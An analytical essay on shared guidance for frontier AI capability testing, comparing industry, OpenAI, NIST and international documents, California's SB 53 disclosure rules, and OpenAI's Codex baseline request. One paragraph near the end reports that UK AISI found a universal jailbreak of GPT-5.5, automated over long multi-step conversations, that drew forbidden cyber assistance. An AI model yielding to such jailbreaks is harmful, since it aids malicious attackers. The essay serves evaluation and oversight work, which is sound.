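A developer that publishes a capability finding may have to defend dozens of choices, such as how many tokens it allowed per attempt or how it counted refusals. It can give evidence for each choice or cite shared guidance, meaning documents on evaluation practice intended for use across organisations. Citing guidance is quicker, but how well this justifies a choice depends on who wrote the guidance, what they based it on and whether it covers that choice.

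The Frontier Model Forum began publishing technical reports on evaluation in April 2025. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. OpenAI published its "shared playbook" for external evaluations in May 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide for external evaluators in July. None of these documents is binding by itself.

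| Document | Author | Basis | Outside review | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, capability assessments (April 2025) | Industry association of six developers | Mainly the members' own practices | Invites comments after publication | Testing safeguards, alignment, monitoring after release, external assessments |
| Frontier Model Forum, third-party assessments (August 2025) | The same association | Approaches that members use or have considered | Invites comments after publication | Wider auditing, legal compliance, general performance |
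| OpenAI, playbook (May 2026) | One developer | Its work with external evaluators, and published evaluations | None mentioned | Tests for misalignment |
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft (January 2026) | A government centre | Tests of frontier models with American AI organisations, and research on measurement | 60 days of public comment | Everything except automated benchmarks |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, guide (July 2026) | Government bodies from nine countries and the EU | Members' work and existing guidance, especially NIST's draft | Meetings with industry and other organisations | Agentic tests, uplift studies, red teaming, writing new tests, interpreting results |

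The last column matters because a developer can't justify a choice by citing a document that doesn't discuss it. A developer could cite the International Network's guide to support how it tuned its prompts, but not to support its choice of harness in a cyber range or its conclusion that a model is below a threshold. There is less guidance on reaching that conclusion than on any other step in the process, although it is the most consequential one.

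### How much authority the documents claim

The Frontier Model Forum says its August 2025 report describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and adds that such standards don't yet exist. The report covers practices that members have "used or considered", so a method's inclusion doesn't show that any company has tried it.

In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum goes further and says that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". This is reasonable for a young science, but it means that hardly any serious method could conflict with the report, so agreeing with the report does little to justify a method.

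OpenAI's playbook is "shared" in the sense that OpenAI wants others to use it. OpenAI is the only named author and says it hopes the advice will inform national and international standards. The playbook is more specific than the Forum's reports. For example, OpenAI asks evaluators to state how many turns, tokens and retries an agent had, how long it ran and what it cost. OpenAI also supports some of the advice with results that readers can look up, including METR's correction of GPT-5.4's time horizon.

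NIST calls the practices in its draft "preliminary" and asked reviewers which were established and which were still emerging. A developer that cites the draft as settled practice therefore claims more than NIST did. Reviewers sent their comments by email, and NIST said it did not plan to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies asked for changes or whether the final text will reflect those requests.

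The comment period on the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2 ended on 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still linking to that draft in July, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. A developer that claims in a system card to follow NIST AI 800-2 should therefore specify the version.

NIST has meanwhile continued to issue drafts. It took comments on another testing framework, AI 200-2, from August to 6 October. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies. "SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, as it does in the new name of CAISI, the centre that wrote the draft. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark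 through CAISSI partnership*.

Guidance on uplift studies would fill a gap, since the International Network's guide leaves them out. The centre's existing tools don't replace such studies. FedScoop describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The best models answered about 67% correctly, but a model's score doesn't show how much better a novice would do with the model's help.

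### What NIST's draft may be missing

One detailed response to the draft is public because its authors released it themselves. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at the university argue that NIST should treat reliability as a goal of evaluation alongside capability. They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
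- robustness, or how well it copes with faults and with changes in wording
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how severe its failures are

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily from models released in early 2024 to those released in late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks.

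The Princeton University researchers' main practical request is that the draft make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft discusses how many times to run each task, but they say it treats this mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran every task five times in their own work.

For dangerous capabilities, an agent's consistency matters because it determines how much an attacker gains by trying again. Suppose two agents each solve five of ten tasks on average. The first always solves the same five, while the second has a 50% chance on every task, and so a 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% chance of solving any given task at least once in five attempts. An attacker with five attempts per task would solve five tasks with the first agent and nearly all ten with the second. A single run of each task would give both agents about the same score.

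Predictability could matter in biology. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices couldn't tell when a model had suggested the wrong DNA sequence. A model that was equally accurate but warned them when it was unsure would probably help them more, but both models would get the same accuracy score.

So an evaluator could follow the draft closely, run each task once and still miss something important. NIST may fix this in the final version. Until then, the comment is a good reason not to treat compliance with the draft as proof that a method is adequate.

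### How the documents borrow from one another

These documents share much of their content, so a system card that cites several of them has less independent support than it may seem to. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the International Network's members and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. The Network published a list of agreed practices in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft. The Network's July guide built on the same draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for details.

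The companies also contribute to government guidance. NIST's draft draws on CAISI's experience working with leading American AI organisations. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum commented on NIST's earlier guidance about misuse risks, and a year later it commented on the outline of a planned testing standard. A practice could therefore start at one developer, spread through the Forum and influence a government document, which the developer could then cite as outside support for the practice.

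The government documents still have some value as independent evidence. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests and have found problems that developers hadn't reported, so they can check companies' claims against their own results. They also have their own interests, and NIST says CAISI takes part in the Network partly to advocate for American interests. But neither has a product launch that depends on the results.

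The Network also consulted people outside government. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that July with industry leaders and civil society organisations. The meeting coincided with the guide's completion, so it may have come too late to change much in it.

The documents have common origins but disagree on some points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as best practice, while the Forum considers it undesirable in some cases. A developer could therefore cite guidance in its support whether or not it wrote down its analysis plan in advance. Anyone checking a citation should also read what the other documents recommend on the same question.

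### What California requires

California's SB 53 gives large developers a legal reason to discuss shared guidance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

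Each of these companies has to publish a safety framework that describes, in the wording recorded by CalMatters, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require a company to adopt any particular standard. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that September, says that the bill prescribes no standards and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had considered NIST's draft and preferred its own method. It is also debatable whether a report by six companies counts as an industry consensus.

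A citation can still have legal consequences. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a framework says that every cyber test will allow 50 million tokens per attempt, in line with published research, the developer must provide that budget, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. It is hard to see how a developer could violate a framework that says only that test budgets are "informed by industry practice".

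The law therefore makes specific commitments enforceable, which gives developers a reason to avoid making them. The incentive is probably modest, since the Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by these duties, though the reputational damage from being caught in a false statement could be greater.

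#### External evaluators and the missing audit

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can do this in a system card. One sentence naming the organisations that tested the model might be enough to meet the requirement on third-party evaluators, even if they had only a few days and no access to a low-refusal version.

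An earlier version of the bill required much more detail, which would have made the disclosures far more useful to readers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, developers would have had to disclose how much access outsiders had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any restrictions on their work or on what they could disclose. Developers would also have had to say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments.

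The committee's July amendments also required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits were to start in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature had removed the requirement by September, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes to opponents' concerns. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly audits.

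The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness for claims about test methods, because the evidence is usually in private logs. An audit could show whether a developer used the budget it promised. Developers may face such checks anyway once the Illinois audit law takes effect.

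### Whether following industry practice is enough

A developer might argue that its method is adequate because it follows industry practice. This argument is partly circular if the developer belongs to the Forum and the practice comes from a Forum report, because this means citing the Forum's description of a practice that the developer itself helped to create. A developer outside the Forum that cited the same report would at least be relying on someone else's judgement.

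The other five members' agreement may still be some evidence for the method, depending on how they reached it. Suppose six companies each have to choose between two ways of scoring refusals, and each has a 70% chance of picking the better one. If they choose independently and all agree, the chance that they all picked the worse method is 0.3⁶/(0.7⁶ + 0.3⁶), or about 0.6%. If five of them copied the first, the chance is still 30%.

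The Forum exists partly to pass information between its members, so their choices are unlikely to be independent. The companies also all want tests to be cheap and fast, and none gains commercially from finding that its model is dangerous. These shared incentives could lead them all to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a method is sound.

A common practice can also become inadequate without anyone behaving badly. Small token budgets were reasonable in cyber tests until newer models could use much larger ones. A developer that kept to the usual budget in early 2026 would have followed industry practice and underestimated its model, as would one that still relied on SWE-bench because the Forum had listed it.

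#### What shared guidance is good for

Defenders of shared guidance can reply that it is useful even if its authors aren't impartial. Developers have run more of these tests on unreleased models than anyone else and have seen failures that outsiders would struggle to anticipate. A small evaluator that reads about broken tasks, leaked answers and unintended refusals can avoid weeks of wasted work. A warning isn't wrong just because it comes from an interested party, especially when it makes that party's own earlier results look worse.

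Common terms also help, although the field doesn't fully have them yet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that NIST's draft uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls capability elicitation. The Network uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks given to a model, but notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. A reader who doesn't know this could easily think two organisations did different things when they did the same thing.

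Comparability may be the strongest argument for using shared guidance. The Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes external assessors' results hard to compare. OpenAI points out that when METR estimates time horizons, it uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and tested models again, so readers could be more confident that a difference in scores came from the models.

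These are good reasons to write shared guidance and follow it by default. They support the claim that a method is recognisable and its results can be compared with others, but they don't show that the method was thorough enough for a particular model. A consistent method can underestimate every model's capabilities by a similar amount, which does little harm to a ranking but could be disastrous when a developer has to decide whether a model is dangerous.

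### Checking a citation

When a developer cites shared guidance, a reader can ask whether the citation identifies a specific requirement, whether the developer's method could have failed it, and whether anyone outside the company checked. The table applies these questions to invented examples.

| Claim in a system card | Specific requirement | Could the method have failed? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
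| "Forum guidance informed our assessments" | None | Hardly, since the Forum accepts any rigorous method | Nobody could say what to check |
| "As the International Network recommends, we chose our prompts on one set of tasks and reported scores on another" | Separate tuning and evaluation sets | Yes, if the sets overlapped or the team looked at the evaluation set early | Possible for an evaluator with the logs |
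| "As NIST's draft suggests, we published our transcripts" | Release of transcripts | Yes, if some were missing | Partly possible for any reader |

The first claim adds nothing to the evidence. The claim about prompts is useful only if someone has examined the logs. An external evaluator could do this in a few hours and confirm the claim in one sentence. The claim about transcripts is the easiest to check, because readers can at least see whether the files exist and whether their number matches the number of runs reported.

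A citation can pass all three checks and still support a bad method, because the guidance itself may be wrong, out of date or meant for another kind of test. For example, separating tuning from evaluation prevents one kind of inflated score but does not correct for a token budget that is too small. The developer should also show its own evidence for the choices that most affect a finding. If it stopped at 10 million tokens, a curve showing that performance had levelled off by then would support that choice better than citations would.

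A developer may also have good reasons to depart from guidance, for instance when an agentic test has too few tasks to split. In that case, the developer tells readers more by explaining its reasons in the card than by claiming to have followed the guidance.

### OpenAI's Codex baseline

OpenAI's most specific request to external evaluators is that they use Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor" when testing the capabilities of its models. This means running at least one baseline through the interface that ordinary users are likely to rely on, rather than testing the model only through a stripped-down one.

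The request addresses a real problem, because a low score from an evaluator whose harness is weaker than a publicly available product is weak evidence of what an attacker could do. Harnesses also affect other developers' models. OpenAI cites results on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed performance and cost. OpenAI calls avoidable underestimates of this kind a "measurement failure", which seems right for a test meant to rule out a danger.

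By asking for a stronger baseline, OpenAI makes evaluators more likely to find a dangerous capability. A company that wanted its model to look harmless would prefer them to use weak tools, so OpenAI's incentives are also less suspicious here than they may appear. Since the baseline is a minimum, evaluators can add any other harness they like.

Evaluators have used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach conclusions unwelcome to OpenAI. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness for their attack. According to OpenAI, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that made the model give forbidden cyber assistance for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The harness applied the method automatically over long, multi-step conversations.

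#### The case against

The concern is that a developer shouldn't shape the methods of the evaluators who check its work. An external test is valuable partly because the evaluator may avoid the developer's mistakes. If Codex ends some runs too early or handles a certain tool badly, OpenAI's own tests and the external baseline will have the same flaw, and their agreement will seem more reassuring than it should.

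Running the baseline also takes time. An evaluator with five working days that spends two of them setting up Codex and checking the results has only three left for its own methods. That may be worthwhile if its own harness is poor, but not if its main contribution is a different way of testing. OpenAI could save the evaluator some of this time by running the baseline itself and sharing the complete logs.

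The request isn't legally binding, but an evaluator that depends on OpenAI for early access may not feel free to refuse. OpenAI also says it shares specific guidance on maximum elicitation with evaluators. Evaluators who follow it should report what OpenAI advised and whether they tried anything else, so that readers can judge how independent the method was.

#### Comparisons between companies

The concern is stronger when the aim is to compare models from different developers. OpenAI suggests that an open-source harness "such as Codex CLI", the command-line version of Codex, could serve as a fixed setup for comparing coding agents. A high score in such a comparison is good publicity, so OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its own models.

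Suppose OpenAI's model completes 60% of tasks in Codex and 52% in a competitor's harness, while the competitor's model completes 50% in Codex and 58% in the competitor's harness. OpenAI's model leads by 10 points when both models use Codex, trails by 6 when both use the competitor's harness, and leads by 2 when each uses the harness that suits it best. All three comparisons are accurate, but someone who sees only the first would be misled about the gap between the models.

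OpenAI recognises part of this problem. It says that building a harness for each task and system would be the ideal way to get the best performance, but that this is impractical at present. Running every model in two or three harnesses from different developers is a compromise that takes less work. It is consistent with OpenAI's advice, which lets evaluators choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance.

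#### Applying the test

The Codex request does well on the three questions. Its requirement is specific, and an evaluator that used only a bare interface would clearly not meet it. An outsider can check whether a report includes the baseline. Because Codex CLI is open source, someone else could also repeat the run on the released model, though not on a low-refusal version.

But these checks would establish only that the evaluator ran Codex, not that Codex brought out the model's best performance. If the model scored 20 points higher on the same tasks in the evaluator's own harness, the Codex baseline would understate what the model could do, even if the evaluator had followed the advice faithfully. A system card that cites the Codex baseline as evidence of thorough elicitation should therefore report at least one result from a harness that OpenAI didn't build.

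OpenAI could also turn its request into a performance standard by accepting any harness that does at least as well as Codex on a sample of tasks with an older model. Evaluators whose harnesses fell short would still have to improve them or use Codex, while the others could spend their limited time on the new model.
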